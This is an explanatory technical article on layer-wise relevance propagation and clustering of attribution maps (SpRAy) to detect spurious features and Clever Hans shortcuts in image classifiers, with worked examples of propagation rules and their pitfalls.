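# Layer-wise relevance propagation and other attribution maps in the search for bias across a dataset

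## Why look for dataset bias in relevance maps

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining the output of a neural network. It divides the network's score for one class, say "horse", among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph. LRP is one of many attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to one output of a model. The scores for one sample and one class form a relevance map, laid out like the input or like one of the network's hidden layers. People usually view a map of the input as a coloured overlay, or heatmap.

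A relevance map explains a single decision. Since 2019, researchers have also computed maps for every sample of a class and grouped them by similarity to find flaws in a dataset that a model has learned to exploit.

### A classifier and a mark in the corner

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. It computes a score called a logit for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. A final step often turns the logits into probabilities.

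Suppose a team trains a classifier to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. The team has 2,000 images, half of them with pneumonia. One of the hospitals that supplied them stamps a small letter in the corner of every film, and it treats mostly severe cases. The images then fall into four groups:

| | Hospital mark | No mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 300 | 700 |
| No pneumonia | 10 | 990 |

The mark is a spurious feature, meaning that it tends to occur with a label in the data but is not part of what the label means. Some papers call this a "confounder" or "artifact" instead. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, define a sample's group label as its class and whether it contains the spurious feature, so each cell of the table is one group. The ten marked images without pneumonia are a minority group, the few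 samples that don't follow the usual link between mark and disease. They are important despite their small number because they are the only images here on which treating the mark as proof of pneumonia leads to a mistake.

Spurious features can be traits of the person pictured as well as stamps on the image. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a classifier that separates blond from non-blond people. The data contain few blond men, so a person's sex becomes a spurious feature for hair colour.

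A model shows Clever Hans behaviour when its correct predictions depend on a spurious feature. The term comes from Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to the questioner's body language.

### Why test accuracy misses the problem

Developers usually test a classifier by measuring its accuracy on images held back from training. If the team sets aside a random fifth of its collection, the test set will hold about 60 marked images with pneumonia and 2 without. A model that calls every marked image pneumonia will get at most 2 of the 400 test images wrong for that reason, which lowers its accuracy by half a percentage point at most. It will also correctly label marked pneumonia images that a model relying on the lungs might miss because they are hard to read. The test can therefore favour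 the flawed model. At a hospital that stamps all its films with the same mark, that model would diagnose every patient with pneumonia.

Something similar happened with real X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. Of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Sorting the pooled test images by hospital, without using anything in the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

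A second experiment in the same study gives stronger evidence that the hospital was the cause. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on test images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on test images from those hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana. The Indiana scores have wide error margins because only 39 of the images were positive, but the gap in the uneven case is well outside them.

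A model can even score well when the evidence it should rely on has been removed. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blacked out a rectangle around the lungs in chest X-rays and trained networks on what remained. The AUC for pneumonia was at least 0.74, against 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a similar case in speech, where Liu and colleagues detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of recordings.

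Two models can also get similar test scores when one of them relies on a flaw in the dataset. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics of small image patches. Both were tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 81.60 and 80.45 out of 100. But LRP assigned most of the Fisher vector model's relevance to a line of text in the lower left corner, a source tag from an online picture collection. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, in both the training and test sets, and people had used the benchmark for years without noticing. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while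 the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

### Bias in the data and reliance in the model

The horse photographs also show why it is necessary to keep two things apart. The tag was in the test images whichever classifier looked at them. Only one of the classifiers used it. (The comparison does not tell us why: the neural network had learned from a later edition of the benchmark, and before that from ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection.)

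The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts. A correlation between the label and an input feature is spurious, whatever its strength, if the feature is not relevant to solving the task as intended. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation, so the shortcut is a property of the model, while the correlation is a property of the data. Most datasets also contain the relevant features, so a model could in theory use only those.

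Recognizing a correlation as spurious requires knowledge of the task. Waterbirds really do appear more often in front of water, and for a habitat classifier the water would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. A photographer's tag that happens to appear only on waterbird pictures comes instead from how someone collected the data, but rejecting it as a cue also requires knowing the task.

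A model can also rely on a spurious feature when the dataset under study doesn't contain the corresponding bias. Suppose the pneumonia classifier is used at a new hospital where marked and unmarked films have the same rate of disease. The model still responds to the mark, and relevance maps for the new images may well show that response, even though the mark doesn't correlate with disease in the new data.

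Relevance maps are computed from the model, so they give direct evidence only about which features the model relies on. To learn about the data, an investigator has to count how often a feature occurs in the images of each class. The maps can also be wrong about what the model relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found that attribution methods sometimes point to a spurious signal that the model does not depend on.

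Researchers use a model to search for flaws in a dataset because a large dataset contains far more regularities than anyone can check, and most of them are harmless. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) argue in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that inspecting the training data directly does not work, because the data do not show which features the model uses. Results from the horse images support this. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs, they got one dense group, arranged by scene and colour. The neural network's relevance maps also formed one dense group, but the Fisher vector model's maps split into several, with the tagged images separate from the rest.

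### Why one map or an average map is not enough

In the invented example, 700 of the 1,000 pneumonia images have no mark. The map for one of these images may show relevance on the lungs and nothing suspicious, even if the mark entirely determines the model's prediction whenever it is present. An investigator who looks at five random maps has a 17% chance (0.7 to the fifth power) of seeing no marked image. If only 2% of the images had the mark, the chance of missing it in fifty maps would be 36%.

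Looking at more maps helps less than one would hope, because people overlook what they do not expect. The neural network in the PASCAL VOC study needed square inputs, so the researchers padded the edges of each picture by repeating its border pixels. On aeroplane pictures this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network came to use as evidence for "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they went through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only after clustering the maps.

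Averaging all the maps of a class also works for cues that are common and nearly always in the same place. The tag in the horse images was such a cue, and the Fisher vector model's average map for "horse" shows positive relevance along the bottom and in the lower left corner, where the tag sits. The signal fades quickly if a cue is rarer or its position varies. Suppose the hospital mark receives half of the total relevance in every image that has it. If 300 of 1,000 images have the mark, always in the same corner, that corner holds 15% of the relevance in the average map. If the mark is spread evenly among the four corners, each holds just under 4%. If only 20 images have the mark, still spread evenly, each corner holds 0.25%, and no one would notice it.

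Averaging attributions over a dataset can also suggest a strategy that the model never uses. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, made a dataset with two features, A and B, in which only A predicted the class for half of the samples and only B for the other half. An average over all samples would show the two features as about equally important, which is not true of any sample. Clustering the attributions of 2,000 test samples gave one group of 953 with a weight of 0.93 on A and another of 1,047 with a weight of 0.95 on B. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, have the same concern, so they average the importance of features only within groups of samples where it is similar.

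This is easier with two named features than with photographs, where nobody has defined "the lower left corner" as a feature in advance. But the principle of grouping the maps before summarising them applies to photographs too.

### The procedure

Lapuschkin and colleagues called their version of this idea spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). The procedure has six steps, counting a final test added to check the result, and a spurious feature can go undetected at any of them.

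1. Choose a target class, which is the class whose logit the maps will explain, and the samples to explain it for. In the example these are "pneumonia" and the 1,000 pneumonia images. If all 1,000 carried the mark, there would be no unmarked images for them to stand apart from, and clustering would not expose it.

2. Compute one relevance map per sample. Some kinds of reliance hardly register in such maps. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* mentions sensitivity to geometric transformations, and Adebayo and colleagues had particular trouble with cues that are not plainly visible, such as a blurred background.

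3. Preprocess the maps. They need a common size, and most people shrink them to save computation and reduce noise. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance within the cells of a 20 by 20 grid. A small mark then shares its cell with whatever lies next to it. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave them much the same result, though the horse tag was an easy case, with strong relevance in a steady position.

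4. Cluster the maps. A rare cue may vanish into a larger cluster, and a common one may be split up. The horse tag ended up in two clusters, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones.

5. Inspect the clusters. Someone has to look at the images and maps in each, work out what they share and decide whether it belongs to the meaning of the label. One of the horse clusters turned on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment, which a hurried inspector might accept as reasonable. Anders and colleagues point out that this judgement often depends on expert knowledge of the field.

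6. Test the suspicion by changing the feature and watching the logit, as with the tag on the sports car. If the edit misses the cue that the model really uses, the logit stays where it was and the inspector wrongly clears the cluster.

Because the clustering step receives only the relevance maps, it can separate only what they already distinguish, whichever algorithm is used. Suppose the hospital's machine made its films slightly darker instead of stamping them, and the model used the darkness over the lungs. Relevance would fall on the lungs whether the model relied on signs of disease or on the darkness, and the two kinds of map could look alike.

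In real X-rays, cues that identify the hospital can be spread across the image. Besides their pneumonia network, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place near the corner of the image, though they do not prove that the pneumonia network used the token. The hospital network did not need the token either. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Information about the hospital was therefore available in most of the image, including places where a radiologist would expect to find signs of disease.

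## How LRP computes a relevance map

LRP divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it. Researchers have proposed several formulas for this division, known as propagation rules, and the map depends on the choice of rule. For the same network and image, one rule can assign relevance to a part of the image where another assigns none.

### Dividing the score

Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds the products together, usually along with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero.

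Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP as a way to trace this computation backwards. The procedure starts at the output, where the logit of the target class becomes the relevance of that output neuron. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum:

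Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution to j from neuron i in the layer below, which is i's value times the weight of the connection. The fraction is i's share of the summed contributions to j. Most neurons feed several others, so the formula adds up the relevance neuron i receives from all the neurons it feeds.

A very small network is enough to follow the arithmetic. It has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, two hidden neurons and one output, for class A:

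- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 1
- A = h₁ + 2h₂ = 5

(A real classifier would have at least one more output, class B, with its own weights and therefore its own map.) Of the 5 points for class A, 3 come from h₁ and 2 from h₂, so the hidden neurons have relevances of 3 and 2. The sum in h₁ consists of 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, and its relevance of 3 splits the same way. The sum in h₂ is 1, with 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. Its relevance of 2 splits in the same proportions, so h₂ passes 4 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. The relevance of x₁ is therefore 1 + 4 = 5, and that of x₂ is 2 − 2 = 0.

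The relevance adds up to 5 in every layer: 5 at the output, 3 + 2 in the hidden layer and 5 + 0 at the input. This property is called conservation, and it holds because each neuron's shares add up to 1. Anders and colleagues compare it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. Conservation lets us read the scores as parts of the logit, with positive scores as evidence for the target class and negative scores as evidence against it.

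But more than one map can satisfy conservation. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, and they gave an example of a bad one, which divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions. In h₂, that would give two thirds of the relevance to x₁ and one third to x₂. The scores would still add up to the neuron's relevance, but both would be positive, even though x₂ lowered the neuron's sum.

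### Where the sum stops being exact

The input scores of a real network rarely add up to the logit exactly, partly because of biases. Suppose h₁ had a bias of 1. Its value would be 4 and the logit 6, but the input scores would still add up to only 5, because the remaining 1 would go to the bias. Samek, Arras and colleagues treat biases this way, as an extra input with its own relevance, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. Bach and colleagues, in one of their examples, instead spread the bias evenly over the inputs. This restores the exact sum but credits pixels with a contribution that came from the bias.

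The other leak comes from a deliberate change to the formula. The basic formula divides by the neuron's sum, which can be close to zero. If a neuron's contributions are 2 and −1.99, its sum is 0.01 and the shares are 200 and −199. Bach and colleagues therefore also proposed the ε rule, which adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. The shares then add up to less than 1, and the remaining relevance is not passed on.

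With ε = 1 in the lower layer of the example, the denominator for h₁ rises from 3 to 4, so h₁ loses a quarter of its relevance. The denominator for h₂ rises from 1 to 2, so h₂ loses half. The map becomes (2.75, 0.5), which adds up to 3.25. Values used in practice are smaller. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) used 0.001, and Rao, Böhle and Schiele used 0.25 in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). Neurons whose inputs are weak or nearly cancel lose the largest share of their relevance, which would otherwise add noise to the map.

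### The propagation rules

For each of six rules, the table gives the share of neuron j's relevance that goes to input i, leaving out biases. The last column shows the example's relevance map when the rule is used in the lower layer and the 0 rule (the basic formula) in the output layer. A superscript plus sets negative numbers to zero, and a superscript minus sets positive numbers to zero.

| Rule | Share for input i | Scores of x₁ and x₂ |
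|---|---|---|
| 0 | xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ | 5 and 0 |
| ε (here 1) | xᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ ± ε) | 2.75 and 0.5 |
| γ (here 1) | xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) | 3.67 and 1.33 |
| αβ (here α = 1, β = 0) | α(xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β(xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ)⁻ | 3 and 2 |
| zᴮ (here for inputs from 0 to 4) | (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − uᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ − lₖwₖⱼ⁺ − uₖwₖⱼ⁻) | 2.33 and 2.67 |
| flat | 1 / number of inputs | 2.5 and 2.5 |

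The γ rule strengthens positive weights before it divides the relevance. With γ = 1, the contributions to h₂ change from 2 and −1 to 4 and −1, so its relevance of 2 splits into 2.67 and −0.67 instead of 4 and −2. Large positive and negative scores offset each other less, and the map becomes less noisy. The rule assumes that inputs are not negative, which is true of ReLU outputs.

The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately and then combines them, with α − β = 1 to preserve the total relevance. (Some papers put a plus sign between the two parts and require α + β = 1, which is the same rule with the sign of β reversed.) The simplest version, called the positive-only or z⁺ rule, sets α = 1 and β = 0 and so ignores negative contributions. Under this rule, all of h₂'s relevance of 2 goes to x₁, while x₂ still has the 2 it received from h₁. The γ rule approaches the positive-only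 rule as γ grows.

When LRP ignores negative contributions and the logit is positive, every score lies between zero and the logit. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) proved in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that the αβ rule in general bounds scores independently of the size of the network's weights, unlike the ε rule. If the logit is negative, however, the positive-only rule gives negative scores to the inputs that supported the class.

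The zᴮ rule is for pixels, which can be negative after preprocessing but have a known lowest value l and highest value u. It credits each pixel with the difference between its actual contribution to a neuron's sum and the lowest contribution it could have made. In the example, x₂ has a negative weight in h₂, so its contribution is lowest at its highest value, 4, where it would lower the sum by 2. It actually lowers the sum by 1, so the rule credits it with the difference, which is 1.

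The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, ignoring their values and weights. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, so the rule spreads the neuron's relevance evenly over that patch. Samek and colleagues recommend it for showing which region a neuron responded to when the detail inside the region does not matter. It would make little sense in a fully connected layer, where each neuron takes input from the entire layer below.

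In this example, whether x₂ looks used depends only on the rule, since it gets no relevance under the 0 rule and 40% under the positive-only rule. Both results reflect something real about the network. x₂ raises the logit by 2 through h₁ and lowers it by 2 through h₂. These effects cancel under the 0 rule, and setting x₂ to 0 does leave the logit at 5. But x₂ can still change the logit, which rises to 7 at x₂ = 6 because h₂ has fallen to zero. If x₂ were the hospital mark on an X-ray, the clustering would find no relevance on the mark in a map made with the 0 rule, but the mark would stand out under the positive-only rule.

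### Deep Taylor decomposition

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) supplied a theory that accounts for most of the rules, which can otherwise look arbitrary. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, through a reference point. If the function is zero at that point, the terms of the expansion show how much each input's difference from the reference point contributed to the output.

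A single expansion of a whole deep network works badly. The function is zero at a great many points, few of them resemble real images, and its gradient, meaning the rate at which the output changes with each input, can vary erratically from one point to the next. Deep Taylor decomposition instead uses one small expansion per neuron. For this purpose it approximates the relevance of neuron j as its value times a constant cⱼ. Input i then receives

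(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) wᵢⱼ cⱼ

where x̃ is the reference point. For h₂ the value is 1 and the relevance 2, so the constant is 2.

Different reference points yield different rules. With (0, 0), the formula gives 4 to x₁ and −2 to x₂, as the 0 rule does. The γ rule with γ = 1 corresponds to (0.33, 1.33), and the positive-only rule to (0.5, 2). At all three points, h₂ is zero. The positive-only rule's point has the same x₂ as the actual input, so x₂ gets no share. The ε rule with ε = 1 corresponds to (0.5, 1), where h₂ is still 0.5, and the rule discards this remaining part of the relevance.

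Samek and colleagues use this to argue for the ε and γ rules, whose reference points lie closer to the actual input than the origin does, so the comparison brings in fewer irrelevant differences. The constants in the theory actually vary, because a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above, and Samek and colleagues argue only that this dependence is weak enough to neglect. The theory also doesn't cover the flat rule or the αβ rule with β above zero. Its main limit is that it identifies what each rule compares the input with, but someone still has to choose which comparison to use.

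### Why practitioners mix rules by depth

Early work used one rule for the whole network, which causes problems that vary with the rule. In a ReLU network, the 0 rule produces the same map as multiplying each input by its gradient, which is itself an attribution method. The gradient is erratic in deep networks, so the maps look like noise. The positive-only rule gives clean maps, but they hardly change with the target class. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) tests both rules on a photograph of a cat and a dog. Used throughout the network, each rule highlights much the same areas for "tiger cat" as for "Bernese mountain dog".

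In all their experiments, Anders and colleagues used the ε rule near the output, the γ rule in the middle and the zᴮ rule at the input. Near the output, evidence against a class helps to distinguish it from other classes, so the rule there should keep negative contributions at full strength. Across the many convolutional layers in the middle, the positive and negative effects of single pixels become hard to separate, which favours a rule that gives more weight to positive contributions. The first layer needs a rule that can handle pixel values. This order is common, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists the γ rule for the upper layers.

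Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the benefit of mixing on two image collections in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. Their mix used the ε or 0 rule in the fully connected layers, the αβ rule with α = 2 in the convolutional layers and the flat rule at the input. For objects that covered at most a quarter of the image, they computed how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box:

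| | PASCAL VOC 2007 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of rules | 30.7% | 39.7% |
| 0 rule throughout | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Positive-only rule throughout | 16.3% | 30.6% |
| Relevance spread evenly over the image | 10.0% | 12.8% |

The positive-only rule did particularly badly on PASCAL VOC because many pictures there show objects of several classes, and the rule tends to highlight all of them. The 0 rule did worse on ImageNet, where Kohlbrenner and colleagues used a deeper network.

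Rao and colleagues tested how the value of γ affects relevance maps. They arranged four images of different classes in a square and measured how much positive relevance fell on the image of the target class. Maps of the input located that image poorly with γ at 0.01 or below, but well with higher values, including the customary 0.25. Their explanation is that relevance near the output is already in roughly the right place, and a high γ preserves its sign as it propagates back to the input by suppressing negative contributions. The map therefore looks better partly because it leaves out some of what the network computed.

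Both experiments give higher scores to maps that put relevance on the object, which is a questionable standard in a search for spurious features. A map that correctly put most of its relevance on the source tag in the PASCAL VOC horse pictures would score badly. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the background on average over many images, but the images that matter here are the exceptions.

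The best mix of rules also varies with the network. For a model that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes, Samek and colleagues used the positive-only rule throughout the image-processing part because it had outperformed a mix in tests on artificial images where the relevant objects were known. They suggest trying this rule first on any unfamiliar ReLU network, since it has no parameter to set. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) considers the main weakness of the approach to be that rules and parameters must be adjusted for each dataset. For clustering, all maps should at least be computed with the same settings, and it is worth repeating the analysis with a second set of settings to see which clusters remain.

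### Cost, software and batch normalisation

Computing an LRP map takes one forward pass through the network to record the value of every neuron and one backward pass to distribute the relevance. Samek and colleagues report that a graphics processor can produce hundreds of maps per second. At 300 per second, the 1,000 pneumonia images in the invented example would take about three seconds, and a million images just under an hour. Methods that cover one part of the image at a time and measure the effect on the output need a new forward pass for every part. Samek and colleagues left such a method out of their image comparison because it required too much computation.

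Deep learning software already runs a backward pass to compute gradients, so an LRP program can replace the derivative in each layer with the chosen rule and reuse the rest of the code. Zennit, a PyTorch library, works this way. Anders and several researchers who worked on the Clever Hans study developed it, along with companion programs for analysing whole datasets. Rao and colleagues used Zennit in their experiments, including for a generalised γ rule that accepts negative inputs.

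Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each channel to keep training stable. After training, it is a fixed formula that turns a value y into g(y − m)/s + b. If y is itself a weighted sum with weights w and bias c, the two steps are equivalent to a single layer with weights gw/s and bias g(c − m)/s + b. Samek and colleagues recommend merging the layers in this way before applying LRP. The network then consists of weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling layers, which summarise small regions by their maximum or average. In maximum pooling, the largest input receives all the relevance. Average pooling is a weighted sum, so LRP treats it like the others.

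Merging the layers can change the map without changing the network's output. If g is negative, the inputs that raise y lower the final value. A positive-only rule that treats the two layers separately would assign relevance to these inputs because they raise y, but in the merged layer their weights are negative, so they would receive none. The CLEVR-XAI study merged the layers in some configurations and applied the convolution rule to batch normalisation in others.

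### Different maps for the same function

Some LRP rules violate implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with the same output for every possible input should also get the same maps. Batch normalisation is a mild case of this problem, and Rao and colleagues showed that the consequences can be severe.

They again arranged four images in a square, but cut every connection between the output for one image and the other three, so that those three could not affect it. Then they inserted an extra layer with two neurons. One collected the signals from the disconnected images with a positive sign and the other with a negative sign. The next layer added the two, so they always cancelled out and the output stayed the same for any input. But the positive-only rule ignored the negative neuron and sent relevance through the positive one, and nearly all of it ended up on the disconnected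 images.

The small network shows the same effect with a third input, x₃ = 3, and an extra layer that passes x₁ and x₂ on unchanged and also computes x₃ and −x₃. Both new values feed into h₁ with a weight of 1. They cancel, so h₁ is still 3 and class A still has a logit of 5, whatever x₃ is. The positive contributions to h₁ are now 1, 2 and 3, so the positive-only rule gives half of h₁'s relevance to x₃, and the map changes from (3, 2) to (2.5, 1, 1.5). The 0 rule sends 3 to x₃ along one path and −3 along the other, so x₃ correctly gets a total relevance of 0.

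One reply to the objection is to bring networks into a standard form before explaining them. The extra layer has no ReLU, so it can be merged with the next layer, as is done with batch normalisation. In the merged layer, the weight of x₃ is 1 − 1 = 0, so x₃ receives no relevance. Merging layers also undoes the construction of Rao and colleagues, although they do not propose it as a reply to the objection.

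Merging linear layers fails, however, when there is a ReLU between them. If two neurons both compute ReLU(x₃) and feed h₁ with weights of 1 and −1, they also cancel completely, but merging can't remove them. A trained network is unlikely to contain such a perfect pair, but partial cancellation is common, as with x₂ in the original example. The 0 rule meets the requirement when a ReLU network uses it throughout, because the gradient depends only on the function that the network computes. But this rule also gives the noisiest maps in deep networks.

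*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that LRP is implementation-invariant only for standard rules on particular families of networks, and that some rules can give relevance to an input that has no effect. In a search for dataset bias, such an input could produce a convincing cluster around a feature that the model does not use. Changing the feature and checking whether the logit changes would reveal the mistake.

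### Transformers

Merging works well for convolutional networks because they consist almost entirely of weighted sums and ReLUs. Transformers, which are used in language models and many recent image classifiers, also multiply computed values by each other. Their attention layers compute from the input how much each word or image patch should draw on the others, then use the results as weights. The proportional rule does not specify how to divide a product's relevance between its two factors.

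Researchers had already met this problem in LSTMs, an older type of network for text and time series, in which a "gate" between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal. Suppose the gate is 0.5, the signal is 4 and their product has a relevance of 2. Samek and colleagues describe three proposals for dividing that relevance. The first assigns all of it to the signal, the second assigns 1 to each, and the third divides it in proportion to their values, which gives the signal 1.78. All three conserve relevance, but the first worked best on standard LSTMs.

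For transformers, Achtibat and colleagues introduced the AttnLRP rules in 2024. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient formulation that closely follows them. This formulation computes a gradient in a single backward pass, with modified derivatives at the activation functions, attention layers and normalisation layers, then multiplies the result by the input. A map therefore still requires only one forward and one backward pass. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of a 2022 extension of LRP applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the ordinary layers between them.

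*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions of LRP neglected the relevance of position, which a transformer must encode separately because attention alone doesn't account for order. This could matter for a mark that always appears in the same corner. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which aims to avoid the need for new rules for each architecture. It works on the graph of elementary operations that deep learning software records during the forward pass, and processes each operation after it has received all its relevance from later operations.

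## Choosing which class to explain and for which samples

LRP explains one class at a time. It starts from that class's logit and sets every other output to zero. Each relevance map therefore shows what raised or lowered that class's score, and an image has as many possible maps as the model has classes.

The small network from the previous section had one output, A = h₁ + 2h₂. Suppose it also has a second, B = 2h₁ − h₂. With h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, the logit for B is 5, the same as for A. h₁ contributes 6 and h₂ contributes −1. Under the 0 rule, h₁ passes 2 to x₁ and 4 to x₂, while h₂ passes −2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The map for B is therefore (0, 5), whereas the map for A was (5, 0). Each map gives one input zero relevance, so someone who looked at only one class would think that input didn't matter.

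### Maps that hardly change with the class

In real networks, the maps for different classes are often much more alike. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, explained images for their three most probable classes and for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The maps were almost identical in all three networks they tried. For photographs of zebras and elephants together, the "zebra" and "African elephant" maps each highlighted both animals. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the ReLUs and pooling layers. Relevance can only reach neurons that were active for the image, and these are the same for every class.

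That can't be the whole explanation, because both hidden neurons in the small network are active whichever class we explain, yet the two maps have nothing in common. Another cause is the positive-only rule, which Gu and colleagues used in every layer above the first. If we use that rule in both layers of the small network, the maps become far more similar, with (3, 2) for A and (1.67, 3.33) for B.

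Keeping negative contributions does not guarantee class-specific maps either. In *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, Gur, Ali and Wolf (2021) removed pixels from ImageNet pictures, starting with the least relevant, and measured how much accuracy the network kept. A class-specific method should do better when it explains the correct class instead of the predicted one. Positive-only LRP scored 26.8 for both classes, and a version that keeps negative contributions through the αβ rule scored 18.8 for both.

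### Subtracting the other classes

One remedy is to start with negative relevance on the other classes. Gu and colleagues' Contrastive LRP sets the target class's starting relevance to its logit and divides an equal amount of negative relevance evenly among the other classes. Softmax-Gradient LRP, which Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) introduced in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, gives more negative relevance to the more probable of the other classes. It uses the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, and sets each class's starting relevance to the rate at which the target's probability p changes with that class's logit. This rate is p(1 − p) for the target class and −pq for another class with probability q.

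Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the first class has a logit of 5. If the first class is the target, the starting relevances are:

| Method | First class (60%) | Second class (30%) | Third class (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LRP | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrastive LRP | 5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Softmax-Gradient LRP | 0.24 | −0.18 | −0.06 |

In both contrastive methods the starting values add up to zero, so the scores in the map are no longer parts of the logit. They show what favours the target class over the others, and evidence that the classes share tends to cancel. Suppose the small network had a third hidden neuron with a value of 4 that fed both A and B with a weight of 1. Both logits would rise to 9. Ordinary LRP would give this neuron a relevance of 4 for either class, but both contrastive methods would give it zero. (The cancellation is exact only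 because the logits are equal. Each class divides its relevance in proportion to its own logit, so some would usually remain.)

In a bias search, a map of one class's logit and a map of the difference between two classes' logits can each miss an effect that the other shows. If a hospital mark raised the logits for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" by the same amount, it would stand out in a map of the "pneumonia" logit but not in a map of the difference, and it would never change a diagnosis. If the mark instead left the "pneumonia" logit alone and lowered the "no pneumonia" logit by 3, an image with logits of 2 for "pneumonia" and 4 for "no pneumonia" would change to 2 and 1, reversing the diagnosis. The mark would then show up in the map of the difference but not in the map of the "pneumonia" logit. Investigators who edit the mark to test for this effect should measure the difference between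 the logits, or the probability, because the "pneumonia" logit would not change.

Starting the explanation from the softmax probability is much like contrasting the target class with the others. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) examined this in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, which repeats Wang and Wang's 2022 experiments. For most gradient-based methods, the map of the softmax probability is proportional to the target's map minus a weighted average of the other classes' maps. Each class's weight is its share of the probability not assigned to the target. In the three-class example, the weights are 0.75 for the second class and 0.25 for the third, which are the Softmax-Gradient values divided by 0.24.

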